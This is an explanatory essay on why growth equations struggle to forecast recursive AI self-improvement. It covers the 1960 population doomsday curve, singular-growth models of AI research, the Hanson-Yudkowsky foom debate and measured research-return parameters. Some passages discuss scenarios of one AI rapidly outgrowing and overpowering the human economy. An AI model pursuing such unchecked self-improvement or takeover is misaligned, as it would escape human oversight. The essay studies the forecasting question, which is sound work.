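# The limits of models in forecasting recursive self-improvement

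## What a model of recursive self-improvement describes and what it leaves out

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. Forecasts of this process usually rest on a descriptive model, a simplified account of how a few chosen variables affect one another, used to predict what will happen rather than to say what should. The forecaster writes an equation that links the variables, estimates its parameters from past data and runs it forward. The model leaves out everything else. People were asking how far to trust such forecasts before the AI industry existed, and human population growth is a well-documented test case.

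### A hyperbola fitted to world population

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, a specialist in cybernetics, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They reasoned that because people communicate and form coalitions to solve problems, a larger population might grow faster instead of running short of food. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), they tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population spanning 2,000 years.

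The fitted curve was a hyperbola, in which the population in any year is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. For 1960, with 66 years to go, that gives 2.7 billion people, close to the true figure of about three billion. The population doubles each time the remaining time halves, and becomes infinite when no time is left. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that the fit put this moment at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

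By the 2020s the world's population was far below the 1960 curve, which gives about 53 billion people for the middle of 2023. The United Nations estimate for 2024 was 8.2 billion.

The failure took a long time to show. The world's annual population growth rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the article, but the total fell behind the curve only around 1993. The yearly growth rate on the hyperbola is one divided by the years remaining, which for 1963 comes to about 1.6 per cent, so the real population was then growing faster than the curve. By 1993 the curve's growth rate had risen to 3 per cent, while real growth had been slowing for three decades. In 1985 the total still matched the forecast well, although the pattern behind the forecast, in which growth sped up as the population rose, had reversed twenty years earlier.

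The equation's only variable was the number of people. It left out contraception, women's education and employment, urban life and what couples wanted for their families, all of which IBTimes UK lists among the reasons fertility fell. Its authors knew of at least one thing that could make growth depart from their curve, because they ended by urging the world to halve its birth rate. SciTechDaily notes that the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The authors also did not expect the population to become infinite. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) takes their real message to be that a centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end, and on that reading they were right.

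More data would not have rescued the date. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with figures running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The hyperbola turns out to describe only the years from about 1700 to 2000, and the refit moves infinity from 2026 to 2030. To get a finite population Yakovenko had to change the equation itself. The new one has a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by decline, whereas the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. (The UN's count for 2024 already leaves the earlier peak almost no room, though Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.)

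### From an argument to an equation

Five years after the population article, the statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

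Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit a step that Good's argument leaves implicit, which is that the design process repeats, with one system building a second and the second building a third. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. That also depends on how large the gains are and how quickly they come, and Good's three steps specify neither. Suppose the second machine is 50 per cent more capable than the first, the third is 25 per cent more capable than the second, and so on, with each percentage gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever as much as 2.4 times as capable as the first.

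Recursive self-improvement covers any loop of this kind, and Ord includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. In that broad sense, it has begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a working paper with authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, cites Anthropic's figures for its own research and development. The share of that work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. An intelligence explosion is the much stronger case in which years of AI progress happen within months or less.

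Models try to supply the missing quantities. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in two parts: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the workforce produces better AI systems. If AI does all of the research, and the workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, the loop reduces to one line:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

A is software quality, or how much useful AI work a given stock of computer chips can do. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. The constant c sets the overall pace and includes everything the modeller holds fixed, such as the stock of chips. The parameter ε (epsilon) equals λ − β, where λ is the return to more research effort and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

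Dividing both sides by A shows that the proportional growth rate of A is cA^ε, so ε determines how that rate changes as the software improves. If ε is below zero, the rate falls as A rises. A still grows without limit; at ε = −0.5, for instance, it grows with the square of time. If ε is zero, the rate is constant and A grows exponentially, doubling at fixed intervals. If ε is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth.

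The three cases differ greatly even when they start at the same speed. In the table below, software quality initially grows at a rate of 0.154 a month, which would double it every four and a half months if the rate held steady.

| ε | First three doublings (months) | Time until A is about 1,000 times its starting value | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | 5.2, 6.8, 8.9 | 19 years | never |
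| 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 45 months | never |
| 0.39 | 3.9, 3.0, 2.3 | 15.5 months | 16.65 months |

An observer would need several months to tell the rows apart, since the first doublings differ by only a few weeks.

The last row is the case that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through, with an ε taken from the central estimates in Chan and colleagues. The date comes from a short calculation. When A obeys the equation and ε is positive, the quantity A^(−ε) falls in a straight line, losing εc every month. A line that falls steadily from a positive value must hit zero, and A^(−ε) can be zero only if A is infinite. Call the starting growth rate g, which equals cA^ε at the outset. The line then reaches zero after

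T* = 1/(εg) = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.65 months.

Most of the rise comes at the end. A is about 26 times its starting value after a year and about 4,000 times after sixteen months, and it goes to infinity in the remaining three weeks.

The population curve belongs to the same family. If ε is 1 and the model describes people instead of software, it gives the hyperbola of 1960, in which one divided by the population falls in a straight line towards zero.

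### How modellers read the infinite date

Researchers who work with these equations don't treat the infinity as a prediction. Chan and colleagues write that such models break down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They add that ε must eventually turn negative as progress nears physical limits. Li and colleagues treat the blow-up date in the same way, offer their numbers as illustrations, and open with von Foerster's date, which was then a month away. Ord compares the practice with physics, where a singularity usefully shows where a model must fail and some new behaviour must take over. Given its numbers, the equation can therefore stay true for at most 16.65 months, and it may fail much sooner.

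Ord defends the approach by arguing that a model can eventually fail and still be right about what matters. If software improves by many orders of magnitude before it reaches a ceiling, a hyperbola could describe nearly all of that improvement, even though it holds for only a short period of calendar time. Chan and colleagues forecast that the pace of progress will increase tenfold within about a year and a half, provided that the returns stay as measured and no other bottleneck appears.

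That is a more modest claim than infinity, but it still needs the equation to hold over a wide range. For the pace to rise tenfold, A has to double about eight and a half times, to some 360 times its starting value. The population hyperbola held over a tenfold range, from about 0.58 billion people in the 1690s to roughly six billion in 2000. If the software equation stopped holding after a tenfold rise in A, the pace of progress would have risen by a factor of about two and a half over ten months. There is no particular reason to expect the software equation to fail at the same multiple as the population one. But the equation has no term for the point at which it stops holding, and that point determines whether the result is a year of faster progress or an intelligence explosion.

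### Three ways for the equation to be wrong

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right numbers to put into a given model. The number that matters most here is ε. Because the blow-up date is 1/(εg), lowering ε from 0.39 to 0.2 moves the blow-up from about 17 months to about 32, and lowering it to zero or less removes the blow-up altogether. The measurements do not rule out such values. Modellers often report the ratio r = λ/β instead of the difference ε, and r is above 1 exactly when ε is above 0. Chan and colleagues give 90 per cent intervals for r in three fields of AI research, and two of the intervals extend below 1. The starting growth rate is also open to dispute. Li and colleagues calculate that the blow-up moves to 19 months if 4.5 months is the actual length of the first doubling rather than a way of expressing the initial rate.

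A forecaster can handle doubts of this sort by running the model many times with different numbers and reporting the spread of dates. Structural uncertainty is harder to handle because it concerns whether the model has the right variables and equations. The power law A^(1+ε) is a convenient choice, but other equations behave differently. If progress were proportional to A log A, as Ord suggests it might be, growth would outrun every exponential yet never reach infinity. Measuring ε could not reveal this, because ε does not appear in that equation. The refitted population curve had the same problem, since three more centuries of good data would have made the date of infinity more precise without raising the possibility of a peak.

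Then there are unmodelled factors, which affect the outcome but have no place in the model, whether or not the forecaster knows of them. Some are well known. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion:

- diminishing returns to research;
- limits on computing power and data;
- tasks that resist automation;
- processes that simply take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

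Diminishing returns are the only limit on self-improvement that the equation includes. It leaves out tasks that resist automation by assuming that AI does all the research, and Chan and colleagues say they ignore computing power and data for simplicity.

Computing power is one such omission. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new ideas, but the equation includes the stock of chips in the constant c, which in effect assumes that chips never become scarce. Chan and colleagues concede that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to be informative, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Whether experiments must grow in that way is unknown, so an error about computing power could affect the forecast more than any plausible error in ε.

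A modeller can add computing power to the equation, and some do. It then becomes part of the model's structure, with its own parameters to estimate. Nobody knows how many other factors are still left out, but they include human decisions, which no equation for A contains. Von Foerster and his students published a population curve and urged the world to act so that it would not come true. Chan and colleagues do something similar when they urge governments to prepare ways to pace and constrain automated AI research. A government that took the advice would make their tenfold acceleration less likely without showing that their estimate of ε was wrong.

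Forecasters disagree about how much these limits weaken a forecast, and their disagreement centres on four questions. The first is whether the choice of equation matters more than any measurement in determining if a model predicts an explosion. The second is whether early data can reveal a wrong equation in time, given that population totals continued for three decades to match an equation that eventually failed. The third is whether the factors outside a model shift its forecast in a predictable direction, such as towards slower progress, or can shift it either way. The fourth is how to quantify what the model leaves out.

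## Yudkowsky and Hanson on which abstractions can forecast an unprecedented event

Anyone who writes a growth equation for AI must choose which features of the world to include. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about how to make that choice in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

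Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself so quickly that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else on Earth. Both men called this "foom". Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent.

Hanson accepted that change could be rapid, and thought the whole world economy might soon double every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about which abstraction to use, meaning a general pattern that keeps some features of a case and drops the others. Hanson relied on patterns economists had found in the history of growth, while Yudkowsky relied on a pattern he called optimisation, the search for rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones, and on what happens when the searcher starts to redesign itself.

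### Hanson's forecast from past growth

Hanson saw the long record of growth as a series of steady rates, with rare, sudden jumps to a faster one. He counted perhaps four transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The table gives doubling times for the human part of the record, in round figures from Hanson's other work on growth.

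| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 67 times |
| Next mode (forecast) | within about a century | a week to a month | 180 to 780 times |

On these figures, hunting lasted about eight doublings and farming about ten, while industry had already lasted about thirteen by 2008, which is roughly why Hanson thought another transition might be overdue. He expected the transition to take a few years at most, and in his closing post he estimated that the growth rate would rise by two or three orders of magnitude.

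The precedents support a range of forecasts. If the next jump matched one of the last two in size, the economy would double every three or twelve weeks, so a doubling time of one week would require a larger jump than either. One of Hanson's fits gives industry a faster underlying rate, which would shorten both figures. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

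### Reasoning from causes

Yudkowsky thought this method could not forecast recursive self-improvement. In "The Weak Inside View" he separated three situations a forecaster may face. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because each part behaves in a precisely known way. When there are many similar past cases and people tend to be optimistic, as with the cost of building projects, forecasters do best to ignore the details and use the record of earlier projects. But some events change the causes that produced the record. Yudkowsky argued that forecasters can then only picture the causal process and draw loose, qualitative conclusions where the support strongly favours one answer. He called this the weak inside view, and it allows a forecaster to say that progress should speed up, but not that a doubling time should halve.

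Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every eighteen months or two years. Human engineers produced that trend with brains that ran at a constant speed. Extending it past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster assumes that the engineers' thinking speed had no effect on the trend. Yudkowsky declined to predict the new curve's shape, or even to say that it would be exponential, but he was sure that progress would be faster.

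"Whence Your Abstractions?" uses the death of Socrates to show how a causal argument can apply to a case nobody has seen. Someone could predict that hemlock will kill him because other people who drank it died, or because coniine, a chemical in hemlock, disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. A chemist could make the second prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, because chemists have observed many other molecules. Yudkowsky made the same point about the origin of life. Nothing in the previous nine billion years resembled a molecule that copies itself, but its atoms behaved as atoms always had.

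Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI has a causal structure that past growth lacked. Natural selection produced the human brain, and people then developed farming, science and computers. Those inventions fed on one another, so progress accelerated, but none of them rebuilt the brain. Writing and science changed how people used their brains, which Yudkowsky counted as a comparatively shallow change. An AI that can redesign its own way of thinking could use its discoveries to improve the system that makes them. All the growth data come from a period in which the design of the thinker was nearly constant, so they give little basis for estimating the effect of changing it.

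### Folding the curve in on itself

In "Recursive Self-Improvement" Yudkowsky wrote the change as a swap of equations. Without the loop, progress y depends on the time t that has passed. With the loop, the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already occurred:

y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y)

Compound interest is the simplest case. An investor has $100,000 in bonds that pay 5 per cent a year and saves four-fifths of the interest. If the investor keeps the savings as cash, the total rises in a straight line and reaches $300,000 after fifty years. If the investor buys more bonds with them, the fund grows by 4 per cent a year and reaches about $711,000. The interest rate and the share saved are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the feedback loop created by reinvesting.

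"Sustained Strong Recursion" applies the swap to Moore's Law. Suppose that chip speeds double with every eighteen months of thinking by engineers, and that the engineers are simulated brains running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. This calculation increases speed only at the end of each doubling. In the equation itself, dy/dt = e^y, speed rises continuously, so the first doubling takes thirteen months and speed becomes infinite after twenty-six.

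In terms of chip speed s, this is ds/dt = cs², the growth equation of the previous section with ε equal to 1. Its solution is the same hyperbola as the population curve of 1960. Yudkowsky did not offer it as a forecast. He pointed out that physics rules out infinite speed, and he thought the example left out the most interesting part, because its engineers become faster but not smarter.

The example provides a test of a loop's strength, which is how much faster the loop runs after a sudden improvement in its product. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's human engineers received computers from ten years in the future, they might double chip speeds every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. Simulated engineers moved onto chips six doublings ahead would work sixty-four times faster. By this test, engineers who only use computers are in a weak loop. Hanson noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert,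 seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky's guess about Intel.

A program that can improve itself will not necessarily improve explosively. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote to revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful revisions and then stopped making progress. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can speed itself up by processing its own code, but only once. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 more, and grows without outside help if each leads to 1.0006 more. He concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or "foom" (improve explosively), and that steady progress at a pace humans could follow would need an improbably exact law of diminishing returns.

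His mathematics does not fully support that conclusion. In that growth equation, a wide range of values of ε at or below zero can spread a thousandfold improvement over years, which is neither a stall nor an explosion within weeks. Yudkowsky answered that a real AI would not follow one smooth equation. He expected it to pass through several linked stages of improvement, with sudden insights and bottlenecks, and the loop to amplify every small irregularity. That may be true, but it depends on his view of how minds improve, not on replacing one equation with another. He wrote that nobody could solve such equations to get a description of a self-improving AI.

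### Many stories for a few data points

Yudkowsky also criticized the patterns that Hanson drew from history. He wrote that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly assumes the conclusion. The decision to group these events together depends on a view of what caused them.

In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky objected more generally that several abstractions can fit the same past data but give different forecasts. Moore's Law may describe how computing power grows with calendar time, with the amount of human thought applied, or with companies' exponentially increasing spending on research and factories. On the last account, it shows diminishing returns. All three accounts fitted equally well for fifty years. Their predictions differ only when money becomes scarce or the researchers think faster.

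A more technical example is an influential economic model of how ideas produce growth, which assumes that researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, say three at a time. A hundred ideas then allow 161,700 combinations and a thousand allow about 166 million, so there are always far more possible ideas than people to explore them. Yudkowsky objected that the data test only whether ideas outnumber explorers. Any theory in which they do would fit the data equally well, so the fit doesn't support the mathematics of combination.

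Hanson's growth modes have the same weakness. The three doubling times in the table give only two jumps, by factors of 250 and 67, and forecasters can draw different predictions from them. One who expects the next jump to be about the average of the first two will predict an economy that doubles every six weeks. One who notices that the second jump was about a quarter the size of the first, and expects the next to shrink in the same proportion, will predict doubling every ten months. A third might deny that there were separate modes and attribute the whole acceleration to larger populations producing more ideas. On that view, growth should have slowed once families became smaller, and there need not be another jump.

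Even a correct trend can mislead a forecaster who combines it with a false assumption. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's Law to estimate the power of supercomputers in 2008, and his estimate was close, if anything slightly low. He also assumed that machines that powerful would match human intelligence. The trend's past accuracy was no evidence for that assumption, which turned out to be false.

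Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson predicted a doubling time of about a month without knowing what the next great invention would be. If it were a series of drugs that each raised intelligence by five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years. If it were an AI redesigning itself, a month seemed far too slow. Hanson replied that his estimate was an unconditional average over all the inventions that might come next, and that he did not claim they would all have the same effect. That answers the complaint, but such an average is of little use for predicting the effect of a particular invention, such as the self-improving AI they were arguing about.

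### Testing near and applying far

Hanson rejected the division of arguments into deep causes and surface likenesses. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy" he used the example of a hammer. People need its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to judge it as a wall decoration. Comparing it to a mask of a similar colour is useless for working out how hard it is to carry, but sensible for choosing what to hang on a wall. Hanson considered no feature deep in itself and judged an abstraction by whether it had proved useful for the purpose at hand. For systems that grow as their knowledge grows, thousands of economists had spent decades proposing abstractions and checking them.

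The rule behind this, given in "Test Near, Apply Far", is to test a new theory on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones. New theories are easy to invent and hard to test against distant, unfamiliar events. If a physicist explained the great voids between galaxies by proposing a new kind of matter, other physicists would want to find or make some nearby before trusting the explanation. Hanson likewise wanted to see Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation account for familiar cases of innovation before anyone used it to predict a machine that would take over the world.

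In his later essay *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson suggests vetting abstractions by looking for examples to see which abstract claims hold in them, and by checking whether abstractions that cover the same subject lead to the same conclusions. He admits that there is no general method, because each field has its own tests. He says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they fail to vet their abstractions. A reader commented on the essay that learned communities can vet their ideas for centuries and still be wrong, as physicians were before the twentieth century, unless something outside the community checks those ideas.

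Hanson saw a close precedent in the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was too weak, because the tools gave only a small boost to the brains that did the real work. This distinction is fair, but it makes recursion a matter of degree. Hanson then asked where the line lay between a weak loop and an explosive one, and Yudkowsky could draw it only in simple models such as the one with the simulated engineers.

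In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" Hanson attacked the argument that an AI must either stall or foom. He imagined a company seeking a million dollars from an investor. The company has studied many models of demand for its product, and in nearly all of them either sales barely grow or profits soon reach billions. It argues that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of making two billion dollars justifies the investment, since a thousandth of two billion is two million. The flaw is that hardly any million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. The share of models that predict an explosion is not evidence of how often explosions happen.

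Yudkowsky pointed out that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, grew explosively, so no universal law rules out explosive growth. Hanson agreed, and claimed only that finding a model with an explosion in it gives little evidence about whether the explosion will happen.

He added that feedback loops are common but rarely cause explosive growth. Better transport enlarges markets, larger markets allow more specialists, and some of those specialists improve transport. Larger populations produce more inventions, and some inventions help feed larger populations. Even with dozens of such loops running at once, growth has usually stayed exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A modeller who picks two factors that speed each other up and leaves out everything that slows them down can easily get a curve that runs to infinity, such as the population hyperbola.

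### Whether Hanson's rule rules out anything new

Yudkowsky asked which abstractions would have predicted human intelligence if an observer had tested them only on what had happened on Earth before it appeared. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence for a decent forecast.

This concession is limited, because a forecaster can apply an old abstraction to a new event. Hanson did this when he forecast an economy that doubles in a month, which no economy has ever done. Some of the tests he proposed, such as checking related abstractions against each other, do not need an earlier case of the event. The causal forecasts that Yudkowsky admired also depend on tests of related cases. Engineers trust their calculations for a new rocket because they have tested fuel, metal and gravity, and a chemist can predict the effect of an untried poison from experiments on other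 molecules.

The rule does miss events driven by a change in something that used to be constant. A forecaster who follows it can predict an unprecedented value for a familiar quantity, such as the growth rate. But if the familiar abstractions treat workers as interchangeable units of labour, studying the past will not show that the design of the worker is about to change. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of black boxes that behaved like humans except that they cost less.

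Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson applied the rule evenly. Hanson had offered his paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" as a promising approach. In it, computers become cheap substitutes for workers as Moore's Law proceeds, but Moore's Law does not speed up when the computers do the research, and no mind thinks faster than a human. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a model could make before it stopped counting as vetted. He thought his simulated engineers needed fewer, yet Hanson dismissed them as too stark. Hanson answered that economists begin with a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed. Yudkowsky replied that these are not equivalent, since ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred can do in a century.

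Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. Economists had treated labour as a single quantity for decades, but only in conditions where speed of thought did not vary, so the good record of that abstraction tells us little about a case where speed rises a thousandfold. Yudkowsky drew a parallel with the financial crisis of 2008, then under way, because the standard models had not allowed house prices to fall. Many people had used those models, but seldom in the conditions that mattered. His argument does not show, however, that his own account of faster and better minds was right.

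### What could show Yudkowsky wrong

Hanson tried to test that account against history. Yudkowsky had written that a few changes to the process of optimisation itself, such as sex and science, mark the great epochs of life. Hanson took this to predict that growth should have risen most when natural selection and human culture appeared, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. He looked at five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 600 million years ago. None matched the first group, and perhaps two matched the second. He thought the human record fit no better. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers, so it seems more likely that farming led to writing than the reverse.

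Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky cared about how fast a process finds better designs, which need not show up in population size or output. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but burns 10 per cent more energy would replace the old kind. The same supply of prey would then support fewer wolves, even though they were better hunters.

The wolf example is sound, but if the growth record cannot count against the theory, some other evidence must be able to. Hanson wrote that he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect it to. Yudkowsky answered that how much support a theory needs depends on how precise its predictions must be. Predicting an exact doubling time requires a close fit to data, while answering a broad question, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils in rocks older than the first animals, requires much less.

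Yudkowsky did offer evidence on one such question, whether better minds become steadily harder to design. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and the human line took only a few million years to diverge from the other apes, after hundreds of millions of years of brain evolution. If returns had been falling sharply, the last steps should have taken longest. Hanson did not think a factor of four came close to showing that returns had held up. The evidence also has a selection problem, since only a species whose ancestors succeeded in the search can look back on how smoothly it went. Even if returns held up as far as human intelligence, they could still fall beyond it. Yudkowsky thought that unlikely because human thinking has so many visible flaws. Hanson answered that a person can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to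 build a car.

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" Yudkowsky went further and named outcomes that his theory did not allow:

- A clumsy self-modifying AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops for good.
- Programmers push an AI that does not modify itself up to that level and somewhat beyond, and it continues to improve smoothly without ever exploding.
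- A large population of specialised AIs trades skills and knowledge, and the whole economy speeds up together.

These checks are real but coarse. Yudkowsky expected a foom to take weeks or hours, but elsewhere he wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years. A theory that allows anything from hours to two years is hard to test before the event. One part of it could be tested earlier. Yudkowsky allowed that researchers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability before any loop took hold, but he thought this unlikely and said it would be some evidence against his view. AI progress up to the early 2020s looked much like that, and in 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had generalised faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

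Einstein's work on gravity shows why such checks matter even to a gifted theorist. Yudkowsky has held him up as someone who found the right theory by reasoning, with little data. In a comment on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, a reader relays a correction from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that Einstein spent more than a year on a wrong path and turned back partly because his calculations did not fit Mercury's observed orbit. Reasoning had narrowed a vast range of theories to a few, and an observation helped him choose among them. No intelligence explosion has happened, so forecasters have no comparable observation to test their theories against.

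### Where the disagreement lies

By the end of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had traced part of their dispute to how much of intelligence comes from architecture and how much from content. Hanson defined architecture as a system's most basic and least modular features, and content as the many separate things it has learned. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and their makers share standards and trade content, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. For a single AI to get far ahead, a few insights into architecture would have to make a very large difference. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough, since he imagined the AI having to overpower the human economy, which is some ten billion times the size of one person. Yudkowsky thought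 intelligence is mostly architecture. He expected an AI to need between two and six orders of magnitude of improvement after its critical point to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more after that.

That dispute concerns whether one AI would pull ahead of the rest. Whether growth would explode at all depends on how much further improvement each improvement in the designer brings about, given that easy gains come first. If each gain leads to more than one further gain of the same size, the loop of improvement accelerates, and otherwise it fades. Yudkowsky thought a causal argument could show that the number of further gains was well above one, although nobody had observed such a loop. Hanson thought the long record of loops that sped up growth without making it explode was the better guide until someone had tested the argument on nearer cases.

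Yudkowsky later moved some way towards Hanson's standard, though he was still confident of an intelligence explosion. His technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), which the book reprints, focuses on the returns on reinvesting intelligence, meaning how much better a mind results when an AI uses its intelligence to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He proposes that each side write down the curves it believes these returns follow, so that everyone can see which curves are inconsistent with the histories of brains, chips and chess programs.

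Yudkowsky and Hanson continued the argument for years. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live debate in 2011, a further post by Hanson in 2014, and an exchange in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go without studying human games.

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson needed a quantity similar to r, the ratio in the newer growth equations, but neither had a measurement of it. Economists have since estimated r from past AI research, which is consistent with Hanson's approach. But humans did nearly all of that research, and if Yudkowsky was right about what changes when the designer can redesign itself, r may change too.

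## The case for growth equations with measured parameters

Economists who study AI research think a small equation can help with disputes like the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because it turns an argument about the nature of intelligence into a question about a few numbers, such as how much faster software improves when a laboratory doubles its research staff. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion can then find out which number they disagree about, and researchers can try to measure it. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who has built several such models, argues that explicit equations also let readers put in their own assumptions and see what follows.

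### From Jones's growth model to a feedback loop

Most of these equations descend from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it gives the rate at which software quality A improves:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

R is research effort, δ is a constant, and λ and β are again the return to effort and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the speedup is smaller because they duplicate some of one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR^λ A^(−β). If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

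As long as people do the research, effort rises only when companies hire more of them. The feedback loop appears once AI does the work. Ord sets the amount of AI labour equal to CA, where C is the stock of computing power and A is how much research each unit of it can do. Putting CA in place of R gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, δC^λ is constant and the equation reduces to the earlier growth equation, with ε = λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β.

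This derivation increases the number of AI workers but not their intelligence, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that makes them smarter. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to smarter systems by assuming that gains in capability raise the effective number of researchers in proportion. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

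### What past research reveals about λ and β

The ratio r = λ/β is simple to measure when growth is steady. If software and research effort have both grown at constant rates, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of new ideas. In that case r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, which is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles.

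For the economy as a whole, r is low. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which make r about 0.3. These values follow work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues covering 1930 to 2015. If AI research resembled research in general, automating it would bring a burst of progress that soon faded, so arguing for an explosion requires evidence that AI software is unusually easy to improve.

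Chan and colleagues take that evidence from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers in three fields as a proxy for research effort. For output, they used existing estimates of how quickly researchers had reduced the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. They then fitted Jones's equation with Bayesian statistics and obtained central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, from 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

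Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, a doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2.6 because the workforce is larger, and halves it because new ideas are harder to find. Overall, the growth rate rises by 31 per cent.

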